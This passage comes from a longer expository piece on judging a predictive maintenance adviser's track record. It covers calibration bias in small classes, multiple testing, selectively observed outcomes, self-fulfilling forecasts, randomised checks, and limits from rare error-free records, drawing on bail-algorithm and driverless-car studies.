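By this rule, the company's record can't support many classes. The 700 "keep running" recommendations in a year have 14 expected failures, too few for two classes with eight each. The 200 pumps at 4.5% just qualify, with nine. The 500 pumps at 1% have only five, so a doubling to 2% could easily go unnoticed. If the "replace" advice came with a stated success rate of 95% and every outcome were visible, its 50 cases a year would take three years to reach 150. The ten shutdowns a year would take 15 years. A later section covers ways to handle such small classes, including partial pooling, which uses evidence from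 similar classes, and the limits the company can set from a record without failures.

The same reasoning shows how much to make of the 15 failures among the 200 pumps at 4.5%. If the adviser was right, the chance of exactly k failures is

C(200, k) × 0.045^k × 0.955^(200 − k)

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k pumps out of 200. Adding this up from k = 15 gives 3.8%, the "about 4%" in the first section. That is below 5%, but only just, since the chance of 14 or more is 6.9%. The company is also entitled to the 3.8% only if it had decided beforehand to look for too many failures and not too few. If it would have been equally interested in either, the figure roughly doubles.

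The test was also quite likely to miss a real error. If the true rate was 7.5%, the company had only a 54% chance of seeing 15 or more failures. A standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 12%. That range includes the 5% repair threshold, so the correction that seemed to be worth £400,000 might be worth nothing.

### Why small classes look miscalibrated

A company could skip these tests, calculate the ECE of each class and place less trust in those with high ECE. This would usually penalise small classes, because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so lucky and unlucky results both raise it instead of cancelling out.

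Even if the adviser's 4.5% is exactly right, the observed rate among 200 pumps will differ from it by an average of 1.2 percentage points. If the company divides the pumps into ten groups of 20, the average difference within a group rises to 3.6 points. A faultless adviser would then appear to be off by more than the three points the company was worried about.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) took the spread of confidence scores from a real image classifier and simulated outcomes for which those scores were perfectly calibrated. With 200 cases in 15 bins, the usual calculation consistently reported a large calibration error, even though the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so the calculation most overstates the error of the classes that deserve the most trust.

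Using a few wide bins reduces this problem, but again lets forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low in the same bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, binning can therefore understate the true error but never overstate it. When they tested a classifier on 25,000 photographs, its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

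One remedy is to subtract the part of the gap that luck would be expected to produce. For a bin with n cases and an observed rate r, the corrected squared gap is

(stated probability − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

For the 200 pumps at 4.5%, the corrected value is 0.00090 − 0.00035 = 0.00055. For the 500 pumps at 1%, it is slightly below zero, which can happen when the true error is small. Their weighted average is 0.00014. The reliability term in the first section was 0.00026, so luck alone would produce nearly half of it. Kumar and colleagues found that this correction, which meteorologists had developed, also needs less data. The number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas without the correction it grows in proportion to the number of bins.

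Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of cases rather than equal widths. They also propose choosing the number of bins from the data, by adding bins until the observed rate falls from one bin to the next, because events should be more frequent when a reasonable forecaster gives them higher probabilities. In their comparison, the subtraction method worked better for perfectly calibrated models, and theirs worked better for miscalibrated ones. The choice of measure can also affect which correction method an analyst selects. In a test with ten image classifiers and three correction methods, using the usual ECE led to the method they estimated to be best for three classifiers, and using their own measure did so for seven.

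Even a better estimate doesn't show whether an error is real. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected measure reject well-calibrated models too often. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops a formal test of calibration, found no clear relation between the size of the corrected error and the test results for a set of image classifiers. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows how to report a range instead of a single figure. For a company without a statistician, the simulation from the Jev study may be the easiest option. It draws imaginary outcomes from the adviser's own probabilities a thousand times, calculates the ECE each time, and counts how often the result is at least as high as the real one.

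### Testing many classes at once

Each additional class adds another chance of a false alarm. If the adviser is sound in 20 separate classes and the company tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A single alarm among 20 classes is therefore very weak evidence that the adviser is unsound in that class.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 classes, each would be tested at 0.25%. The 15 pump failures would no longer count as an alarm, because an alarm would require 19. At this stricter level, the company would also need about 300 outcomes in each class, instead of 150, to detect that a stated success rate of 95% is really 90%.

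By contrast, multiple testing can't explain the results for Jev. With 31 tests at the 5% level, one or two false positives would be normal, but 24 of the tests were significant.

The 20 tests in this calculation are visible, but many more can go unnoticed if people choose the classes after seeing the results. Suppose an engineer looks for a pattern in the pump failures using ten yes/no features, such as whether the pump is old, submersible or made by a certain firm. The features define 20 classes singly and another 180 in pairs. Even if the adviser is sound in every class, up to ten of these 200 should look significantly bad at the 5% level. The engineer might report only the most striking one, perhaps "old submersible pumps", and a reader could not tell that 199 others had been examined.

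Guo and colleagues measured a small version of this effect. They compared one general question to Jev with the best of many specially worded questions for each benchmark. When they chose the best question on half of the cases and scored it on the other half, its median advantage in AUC over the general question was only 0.006. Choosing and scoring on the same cases would have inflated its AUC by 0.008, more than the whole advantage.

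In the worst case, the class depends on the outcome itself. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts were excellent. The mayor of A complains that on the sunny days, the forecaster gave her city a much higher chance of rain than B. She is right, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Similarly, an adviser will always look terrible on the class "pumps that failed after we were told to keep them running", because it includes only failures.

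A class therefore has to depend only on information available when the adviser made the recommendation. The company should also write down its classes before the outcomes arrive, along with the test for each class and the date of that test. The date matters because testing the same class every month adds more chances of a false alarm, which a later section discusses. The list could be short, with "keep running" at 1% and at 4.5% as two entries, plus a few distinctions the company's engineers already suspect matter, such as clean water versus sewage.

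People will still notice patterns that nobody listed, and some will be real. The company can test such a pattern on the next batch of outcomes. If it noticed the 15 failures among the sewage pumps only after it had tried dividing the pumps by age, maker and depth, those failures are weak evidence. It can add sewage pumps to the list and start a new count from that date. With 200 such pumps a year, it would take nearly two years to reach the 350 outcomes that give an 80% chance of confirming a true failure rate of 7.5%.

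## What if the advice hides or changes the outcome?

All these counts are useful only if the company can see whether the adviser was right. It can't do that for the 50 pumps it replaced last year, because nobody will ever know which of them would have failed within 90 days. The record would look the same whether the adviser prevented dozens of breakdowns or wasted £1.5 million on new pumps.

Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. For example, a crew may take better care of a pump after a warning that it will fail. If engineers reject the worst recommendations, the record won't show how badly those would have turned out.

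### Outcomes that the decision hides

A decision can determine which outcomes anyone is able to observe. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) explain this with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

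Outcomes are missing only for the pumps that were replaced. The water company sees every failure that follows "keep running", but it can't see which replacements were unnecessary. A manager who learned only from visible mistakes would replace more and more pumps. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, an article on bail algorithms, notes that people can similarly see when leniency was a mistake but not when harshness was, which may push decision-makers to be harsher.

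The company can still estimate a range for the failure rate it would have seen if it had left alone all 750 pumps in the "keep running" and "replace" classes. Of the 700 it did leave alone, 21 failed. If none of the other 50 would have failed, the rate is 21/750, or 2.8%. If all 50 would have failed, it is 71/750, or 9.5%. The true rate must lie between these two figures, which statisticians call bounds. The calculation needs no assumption about why the company replaced those 50 pumps.

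The distance between the bounds is the share of outcomes that are missing, here 50/750, or 6.7 percentage points. If the company added the "repair" and "shut down the station" classes, the range for all 1,000 pumps would be 2.1% to 32.1%. For the "replace" class alone, the range is 0% to 100%, so the bounds are useless for the class where the company most needs them.

Engineers can narrow the range by setting limits on how many of the replaced pumps would have failed. If they are sure that between 5 and 30 of the 50 would have, the range for the 750 shrinks to between 3.5% and 6.8%. This narrower range is only as reliable as the limits they set.

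Bounds can be more useful for comparing two policies than for measuring one. According to the first section, repairing the 200 pumps at 4.5% would have saved £400,000. That policy and the company's actual one both replace the same 50 pumps, so what would have happened to those pumps without replacement can't affect the comparison.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) develop this kind of comparison for algorithms that make yes/no decisions about two groups of people, such as loan applicants. They measure accuracy by how often the decisions are wrong in each group, and fairness by how close the two groups' acceptance rates are. An algorithm is efficient if no alternative improves on it in one respect without doing worse in another. Their method checks whether the current algorithm would be efficient under at least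 one possible set of missing outcomes. If it wouldn't, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

An analyst can sometimes compare two algorithms without knowing either one's error rate, because the same missing outcomes have to be used for both. The analyst can't score one algorithm as if rejected applicants would have repaid their loans and the other as if those same applicants would have defaulted. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its applications to real data are still in progress.

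### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When several people make the same kind of decision, the more lenient ones reveal outcomes that the stricter ones hide. Suppose two engineers each review 200 pumps, assigned by a rota, and decide which to leave running. Engineer A leaves 190 running, and 12 of them fail. Engineer B is stricter and leaves 170 running, and 8 of them fail.

A test of the adviser starts with the 190 pumps that A left running and removes the 20 that the adviser rated riskiest. If 7 of those 20 failed, the remaining 170 had 5 failures. Using the adviser's ranking on A's pumps would have left as many running as B did, with 5 failures instead of 8. The outcomes are all known because A left all 190 pumps running. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction, and they tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

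The comparison depends on the rota, because if A tended to get newer pumps, A's failures would be a poor guide to B's. It also can't show what would happen if more pumps were left running than A allowed, since the outcomes for the ten pumps A didn't leave running are unknown. It tests A's judgement combined with the adviser's ranking, so if A was unusually good at spotting the ten worst pumps, the adviser gets some of the credit. With numbers this small, the difference between 5 and 8 could easily be luck.

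Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on a much larger scale in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. They released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict failure to appear from age, current charge and criminal record, and tested it on cases left out of its training data.

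Some of the evidence required no guesses about jailed defendants. According to the 2017 working paper, the algorithm gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of failing to appear. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

A judge might have known about these risks but been reluctant to jail people. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courthouse at similar times, where chance largely determined who heard which case. The extra people whom strict judges jailed were not the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released, as they should have been if strict judges ranked defendants by risk as the algorithm did. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. They could have achieved the same reduction by following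 the algorithm's ranking and jailing an extra 6.3%. The researchers also found evidence that the most lenient judges did not have a special ability to screen out bad risks.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision. Failures to appear fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. These figures depend on a stronger assumption, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

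That could mislead if judges jailed people for good reasons that the file doesn't contain. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information can make both predictions and evaluations wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues had some evidence that this information mattered little here. They built a second model that predicted each judge's decisions from the recorded facts alone. Releasing defendants in the order given by this "predicted judge" worked better than the real judges' decisions, so the other factors judges responded to seem to have made their decisions worse on average. The main results also remained under fairly extreme assumptions about unrecorded information.

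An average can hide judges who used private information well. A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, described in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, used the same number of New York decisions. It found that at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, which means choosing whatever gives the best average result by some consistent set of aims and beliefs. For many of the judges, the test didn't show any error.

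*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, something that affects whether an outcome is visible but has no other connection with the outcome. The company could use the same approach if it has enough engineers and a rota that assigns pumps without regard to their condition. If the best engineer always gets the worst pumps, the choice of engineer can't serve as an instrumental variable.

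### Forecasts that change what happens

Advice can change outcomes as well as determine which ones people see. Suppose the company has 100 old pumps and 100 new ones. With routine servicing, 20% of the old pumps and 5% of the new ones would fail, and the adviser forecasts exactly that. The company could respond to the 20% forecast by giving the old pumps extra servicing, or it could decide that they are nearly worn out and stop servicing them.

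| Treatment of old pumps | Old pumps failing | New pumps failing | Adviser's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine servicing | 20 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Extra servicing | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| No servicing | 40 | 5 | 0.75 |

When the company uses the forecasts well, it prevents 15 failures, but discrimination (AUC) falls to chance, so the adviser appears to have no skill. When it uses them badly, it causes 20 failures, and the adviser appears more skilful than before.

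Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the bad case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. For example, a model might predict short survival for patients with a certain kind of tumour. Doctors might then spare those patients a burdensome treatment that would have helped them. The patients die sooner, and the model looks at least as good as before at identifying who will die.

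The formal result covers a simple setting with two groups of patients whom doctors treated alike before they had the model. The model's forecasts then lead doctors to change the treatment of one group. If the change harms the group with the worse forecast, the gap between the groups' outcomes grows and the AUC rises. With many groups, or with treatment that already varied, the AUC could rise or fall. The result shows that a model can have a good AUC after deployment and still harm patients, not that models with a good AUC usually do harm.

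Calibration would expose the problem at first, since the adviser forecast a 20% failure rate for the old pumps and 40% failed. But the company might treat this as a forecasting error and raise the forecast to 40%. The adviser would then be perfectly calibrated, and the higher figure would seem to confirm that the old pumps weren't worth servicing. The same kind of correction can also do damage when extra servicing has reduced failures. If the company lowered the forecast to 5% to match the improved results, it might stop the extra servicing, and the failure rate would go back to 20%.

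Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed the outcomes. If old pumps still fail at a rate of 20% after the company changes their servicing, the change made no difference to failures. They conclude that such a model is useless for decisions. That seems too strong for the water company, which could use this finding to save money by stopping servicing that doesn't work. Calibration can also hide changes when different pumps share a forecast, because fewer failures among some can offset more failures among others.

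The pump adviser forecasts the risk of failure "if left alone", meaning without any special response, so a pump whose load the crew has eased no longer tests the forecast. The company should record what the crew did and not count that pump's survival as a false alarm. It still can't know whether the pump would have failed if left alone, just as it can't for a replaced pump.

To find out whether the advice helps, the company can compare pumps or stations that have the adviser with similar ones that don't. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that researchers should generally evaluate predictive systems by their effects on decisions and outcomes. They mention an employment service that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for recommending job programmes, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. A trial like that measures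 the effect of providing advice, whether or not anyone follows it, so a disappointing result may not mean that the advice was bad.

### Errors that reviewers catch

Overrides cause a similar problem. Suppose the adviser recommends "keep running" for 200 pumps with motor trouble and 200 with faults in their control software. In both classes, 20 pumps would fail if left alone. The engineers know motors well and software badly:

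| | Motors | Control software |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep running" recommendations | 200 | 200 |
| Would fail if left alone | 20 | 20 |
| Failing pumps that engineers repair in time | 15 | 3 |
| Sound pumps that engineers repair anyway | 5 | 7 |
| Pumps left running | 180 | 190 |
| Failures seen | 5 | 17 |
| Failure rate in the record | 2.8% | 8.9% |

The adviser is equally good at both, with a failure rate of 10%. It looks three times better on motors in the record entirely because of the engineers. If the company concluded that motor advice no longer needed review, it would remove the check where it was preventing the most failures, and motor failures would rise from 5 to 20.

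We can at least notice this problem by calculating bounds on the failure rates. If none of the 20 motor pumps that the engineers repaired would have failed, the adviser's failure rate on motors was 5/200, or 2.5%. If all 20 would have failed, it was 25/200, or 12.5%. For control software, the range is 8.5% to 13.5%. The ranges overlap, so we can't conclude from the record that the adviser is better on motors.

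Overrides don't always make the adviser look better than it is. If engineers picked pumps to repair at random, the failure rate among the rest would still be about right. If they tended to reject the good advice, the record would make the adviser look worse than it is. Experienced people can depart from a statistical prediction without improving on it, as the New York judges did. To find out whether the engineers' overrides help, the company needs to see what happens when some of them aren't carried out.

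### Leaving a few decisions to chance

The company can reveal some hidden outcomes by leaving a few randomly chosen pumps in place. Suppose it had chosen 10 of the 50 "replace" pumps by lottery and left them running for 90 days, and 4 had failed. Each pump had a one-in-five chance of being chosen, so each chosen pump represents five. The estimate for all 50 is 4 × 5 = 20 failures, or 40%.

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If π is the chance that a case's outcome would be visible, and y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over N cases is

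(1/N) × Σ y/π

where the sum covers only the visible outcomes. The "keep running" pumps have π = 1, so their 21 failures count once each. The estimate for all 750 pumps is therefore (21 + 20)/750, or 5.5%.

The information from the lottery would have cost only £20,000. At the prices used earlier, the four failures cost £320,000, while replacing all ten pumps would have cost £300,000. The real cost is higher, because some of the six pumps that didn't fail will soon need replacing anyway.

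Ten outcomes leave a lot of uncertainty. With 4 failures among 10 pumps, a standard 95% interval is about 12% to 74%, which puts the failure rate for all 750 pumps between about 3.6% and 7.7%. That is narrower than the bounds of 2.8% and 9.5% but still wide. A smaller lottery would leave much more uncertainty. If the company had left only one pump running, its outcome would have stood for all 50, and their estimated failure rate could only have been 0% or 100%.

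The method assumes that people follow the lottery's result. If a pump selected to be left alone looks dangerous and the crew quietly eases its load, the outcome no longer shows what would have happened without intervention. The company should also hold the draw only after the adviser and the engineer have recorded their views, so that neither can change their view to fit the result.

A lottery can also test overrides. When an engineer wants to repair a pump that the adviser would leave running, the company could follow the adviser in a random one in ten cases. Each outcome would then represent ten overrides. With the 20 motor overrides in the example above, only two pumps would be left running, so the company would need several years of results.

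Without a lottery, an analyst can estimate π from past decisions, for instance by finding that engineers left 30% of old, high-vibration sewage pumps running. Liu, Molinari and Velez set out the two assumptions this requires. The first is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among cases with the same recorded features, the decision carries no information about the outcome. This is false if an engineer replaced a pump because of a noise nobody recorded. The second is strict overlap, meaning that every kind of case has a reasonable chance of a visible outcome.

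Overlap often fails for the most serious cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of defendants whom a judge can't legally release. Weighting can't make up for a group in which nobody has seen any outcomes. The paper suggests using the experts' judgement where they consistently agree. If every engineer would have replaced a certain kind of pump, the company might count those pumps as failures. This is reasonable when the experts have good grounds for agreeing, but if they all make the same mistake, it would be recorded as data.

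### When a lottery is unacceptable

The company shouldn't choose at random what to do with a pump if a failure could seriously harm people who haven't agreed to the risk and there is already good reason to think that one option is safer. It would be wrong to risk the only pump that supplies a hospital just to improve a record, or to ignore "shut down the station" if the station might flood a street. In the bail example, a court can't jail people by lottery, and releasing a defendant whom a judge considers dangerous just to improve the statistics would put others at risk.

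Choosing by lottery is easier to defend when the options look about equally good. Replacing a pump for £30,000 to avoid a failure costing £80,000 makes sense if the chance of failure is above 37.5%, so the company has little to lose by choosing at random when the forecast is 35% or 40%. But it would learn little about pumps far from that threshold, such as those the adviser put at 90%.

The company might also be able to randomise the order of the work. If its crews can replace only four pumps a week, most of the 50 will have to wait. Drawing lots for the order creates groups of pumps that differ only in how long they wait, and the failures among those still waiting show how risky the pumps were over that time. The shortage of crews would have exposed people to the risk of waiting anyway. But the draw is acceptable only if the company leaves out the pumps that clearly can't wait and replaces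 those first.

*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) studies a decision-maker who sees outcomes only for accepted cases and wants the best results over time. When the cases are indistinguishable, the best policy is to start with a lenient threshold for acceptance and make it stricter as outcomes accumulate. Early outcomes are worth more because they can improve more later decisions. For the water company, this is a reason to run more checks in a new adviser's first years than in later ones, as long as the adviser doesn't change.

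### An adviser that learns from its own record

Suppliers often retrain a model on recent results. If the old model's advice determined which outcomes people could see, the retrained model learns only from those outcomes, and its own advice then determines which ones they see next.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only one type of applicant, who make up 10% of the total. The lender's model is so simple that raising its forecast of repayment for one type lowers its forecast for the other. If it were trained on everyone's outcomes, the best it could do would be to forecast a 50% chance of repayment for both types. When it is retrained only on accepted loans, which have all been repaid, its forecast rises as high as it can for the accepted type and falls as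 low as it can for the other 90% of applicants. The lender therefore keeps rejecting them and never sees that they would have repaid.

No applicant in this example changes behaviour because of the model, so recording outcomes selectively is enough to cause the error. The example is deliberately extreme, and its model is very crude. A more flexible model wouldn't have to lower one forecast to raise the other, but there would still be no evidence about the rejected applicants.

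In Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy, someone specifies a range that contains the true probability for each case with a hidden outcome. The model then trains on the real outcomes where they are visible and on a pessimistic estimate of its error where they aren't. They prove that this keeps the retrained model within a limited distance of the one that complete outcomes would have produced. For a common type of model, the limit for one round of retraining is proportional to the average width of the ranges, counting visible outcomes as zero. If engineers put the risk for each of the 50 replaced pumps between 10% and 60%, the average width over all 750 pumps is (50/750) × 50, or 3.3 percentage points. That is also the distance between the narrowed bounds calculated earlier.

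In simulated lending, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome visible. The guarantee depends on the ranges being right. A range from 0% to 100% is always right but gives the weakest guarantee, and a narrower one requires knowledge about the rejected cases that the record may not contain. Cases that an earlier version of the model accepted can help to narrow the ranges, given an extra assumption about how much the probabilities can change between versions. The water company could use such cases if it kept old entries along with the adviser's version, since an earlier version may have left running the kinds of pump that the current one always replaces.

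## What can a record show when the important decisions are rare?

The methods in the last section can reveal hidden outcomes, but they can't add more cases to the record when a decision is rare. The water company's adviser recommends shutting down a station only ten times a year. Suppose a crew opens the equipment after each shutdown, and the company counts the shutdown as an error if the crew finds no dangerous fault. Last year the crews found a dangerous fault every time.

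Ten correct shutdowns out of ten in a year don't prove that an adviser is reliable, because an adviser that was wrong about one shutdown in five would still have an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

### What a clean record can rule out

If the adviser's true error rate is e, it has a chance of 1 − e of getting one shutdown right and (1 − e)^N of getting N right in a row. By the usual convention, the company can rule out an error rate if it would produce such a clean record no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − e)^N equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

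N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

To rule out an error rate of 1%, the company needs −2.996 / −0.01005, or 299 correct shutdowns without an error. Solving the equation for e instead gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves open:

| Shutdowns without an error | Years at ten a year | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 3 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 30 | 1.0% |

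After a perfect year, the adviser might still be wrong on about one shutdown in four. The 25.9% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, because a perfect record would be even more likely if the adviser never made a mistake.

The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/N, where N is the number of clean results. It works because the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small e, the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e, so N is about 3/e. The rule gives 1% for 300 clean results and 30% for ten. The figure for ten is a little above the exact limit of 25.9% because the approximation is less accurate when e is not small.

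If one shutdown turns out to have been needless, the company needs 473 shutdowns in total, instead of 299, to rule out a 1% error rate. The cases must also be independent, as with the earlier formulas, so six shutdowns prompted by the same flood warning count as little more than one test.

### The risk over many decisions

With an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one error in 100 decisions is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At ten shutdowns a year, the company would have about a 10% chance of at least one needless shutdown in any one year and a 63% chance over ten years.

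The company might therefore prefer to limit the risk over the whole period. To have no more than a 5% chance of any error in 100 shutdowns, the adviser would need an error rate of about 0.05% per shutdown. Proving that would take about 5,840 shutdowns without an error, or 584 years.

Errors with a common cause also change this calculation. If the adviser misreads one type of sensor, it may be right about every shutdown for years and then wrong about several in a week. The chance of at least one error over the period is then below 63%, but the errors could leave several districts without water at once.

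### Borrowing evidence from similar classes

Partial pooling reduces the number of outcomes a small class needs. It estimates the class's error rate partly from its own results and partly from those of similar classes. Suppose that crews also check for faults after repairs and replacements, and that about 5% of this advice turns out to have been needless. The company decides to give this figure the weight of 40 decisions. In effect, it starts with 40 imaginary shutdowns, of which two were needless, and adds the ten real ones:

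(2 + 0) / (40 + 10) = 4%

In general, for a class with n decisions and k errors, where similar classes have an error rate m with weight w, the estimate is

(w × m + k) / (w + n)

As real results accumulate, they gradually take over. After 300 clean shutdowns, the estimate would be 2/340, or 0.6%.

Statisticians can get an upper limit on the error rate from a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible rate is. Before the company has seen any shutdowns, the curve's parameters are 2 and 38, the numbers of imaginary errors and successes. Ten results without an error change them to 2 and 48, which gives a 95% probability that the error rate is below 9.3%.

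The 9.3% limit is far lower than 25.9%, mostly because of the imaginary decisions. They give a limit of 11.6% on their own, and the ten real shutdowns lowered it by only about two percentage points. The 25.9% limit doesn't depend on what anyone believed beforehand, because an adviser with that error rate would have a perfect year one time in 20 regardless. The 9.3% limit holds only for someone who accepts that shutdowns resemble repairs and replacements.

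The weight of 40 is an assumption about how similar the classes are. It implies that their true error rates typically differ from the 5% average by √(0.05 × 0.95 / 41), or 3.4 percentage points. A company with dozens of classes could estimate that spread from its record. This company has only two classes to compare with shutdowns, so its weight is mostly a guess.

Insurers call this method credibility weighting. The weight on a class's own results is n/(n + w), which is 10/50 here, so the company's shutdowns have a credibility of 20%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the idea to insuring driverless cars when the conditions they drive in change.

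### Are the rare cases like the common ones?

Two comparisons of driverless taxis show how pooling can help or mislead. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports a study of the taxi company Waymo. Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, Waymo's rate from 2021 to 2024 was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where service had only just begun. An analyst using partial pooling would have treated the Austin figure as partly bad luck and moved it towards the others. Later data make that look reasonable. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had, though injury crashes are a different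 measure, so this isn't a clean test of the earlier figure.

Pooling the records of Waymo and Cruise, rival companies that both ran driverless cars in San Francisco, would have been badly misleading. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared their first driverless miles. Waymo had about 14 crashes per million miles, while Cruise had about 59 under one of its permits and 64 under the other. Their combined rate would have been about 34, more than double Waymo's and little more than half of Cruise's.

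Shutdowns may be unlike the company's routine decisions. They may be harder, because the adviser considers a shutdown only when several readings look wrong at once. They may also be unfamiliar, since neither the adviser nor the engineers have seen many. And the engineers may disagree about what counts as a dangerous fault, in which case the count of ten "correct" shutdowns depends on who did the inspections.

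The company can look for signs of each problem in the records it already has. The adviser's failure estimates were about right for the pumps it called safest but too low for the 200 it put at 4.5%, so it may do worse as the danger rises. The company could also compare the adviser's errors on familiar and unfamiliar repairs, and ask two engineers to judge each inspection separately. If they agree on 95% of repairs but only 70% of shutdowns, the clean record is weaker evidence than it seems.

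Suppose these checks suggest that the adviser's error rate on difficult cases is 15%. With the same weight of 40, the same ten clean shutdowns then lead to a very different conclusion:

| Evidence used | Estimated error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The ten shutdowns alone | 0% | 25.9% |
| With similar classes at 5% | 4% | 9% |
| With difficult cases at 15% | 12% | 20% |

The ten shutdowns are weak evidence about which row is right. An adviser with a 5% error rate would get all ten right 60% of the time, and one with a 15% error rate would do so 20% of the time, so the record favours the lower rate by only three to one. I think the company should work out its limit under the least favourable assumption that its engineers find plausible, and use a more favourable figure only once it has the evidence to support it.

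### When one mistake outweighs a year of good advice

If the adviser got all ten shutdowns wrong and its other 990 recommendations right, it would still be right 99% of the time. Its overall accuracy would barely reflect its failure on the decisions that matter most.

Costs make the problem clearer. Suppose a needless shutdown costs £2 million in emergency water supplies and compensation. By the figures in the second section, the 700 "keep running" recommendations saved £1.12 million compared with repairing every pump, so one needless shutdown would wipe out the year's saving and more. The next table shows the yearly loss that each class's record leaves open:

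| | "Keep running" at 1% | "Shut down the station" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations a year | 500 | 10 |
| Bad outcomes seen | 6 | 0 |
| Highest rate not ruled out | 2.4% | 25.9% |
| Cost of each | £80,000 | £2 million |
| Possible yearly loss | £0.9 million | £5.2 million |

The class with the perfect record has the larger possible loss. If the company used observed error rates to decide which classes to trust, it would drop its checks on shutdowns first.

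The rule of three also shows how much evidence a costly decision needs. Suppose the company can accept an average loss from errors of £20,000 per shutdown. With an error costing £2 million, the acceptable error rate is 1%, which takes about 300 clean shutdowns to demonstrate. If an error cost £20 million, the acceptable rate would be 0.1% and the company would need 3,000. In general,

N ≈ 3 × cost of an error / acceptable average loss

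so the evidence required grows in proportion to the cost of a mistake. Unfortunately, the costliest decisions are often the ones that come up least.

Minor events are easier to study. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) divided collisions into four levels of severity and noted that the two lower levels were much more frequent. The 6.1 million miles that Waymo had driven with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate or large differences at those levels. The next section considers whether minor events, near misses or simulated emergencies can stand in for serious ones.

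The opposite mistake, leaving a dangerous station running, appears under "keep running" rather than in the shutdown class, perhaps as one failure among 21. To find such mistakes, the company should also group its recommendations by how much harm a failure at that station could do, and it should estimate that harm before anyone knows the outcome.

### Judging only the disasters

After a station floods a street, people will ask who predicted it. If the company judges advisers only on such cases, it will favour whichever one predicts floods most often.

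The 21 failures among the "keep running" pumps show how this happens. Imagine a second adviser, an alarmist, that gives every pump a 90% chance of failure. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

| | The 21 pumps that failed | All 700 pumps |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| The alarmist | 0.01 | 0.79 |

The alarmist looks almost perfect when judged only on the pumps that failed, but its score across all the pumps is more than 27 times as bad as the adviser's.

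Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, gave the problem its name and showed that it can discredit even the best possible forecaster. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with a predictable part and an unpredictable part. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and stated it. An "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5, a large amount when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. A third forecaster always gave the overall average. The researchers then measured each one's mean squared error:

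| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Overall average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

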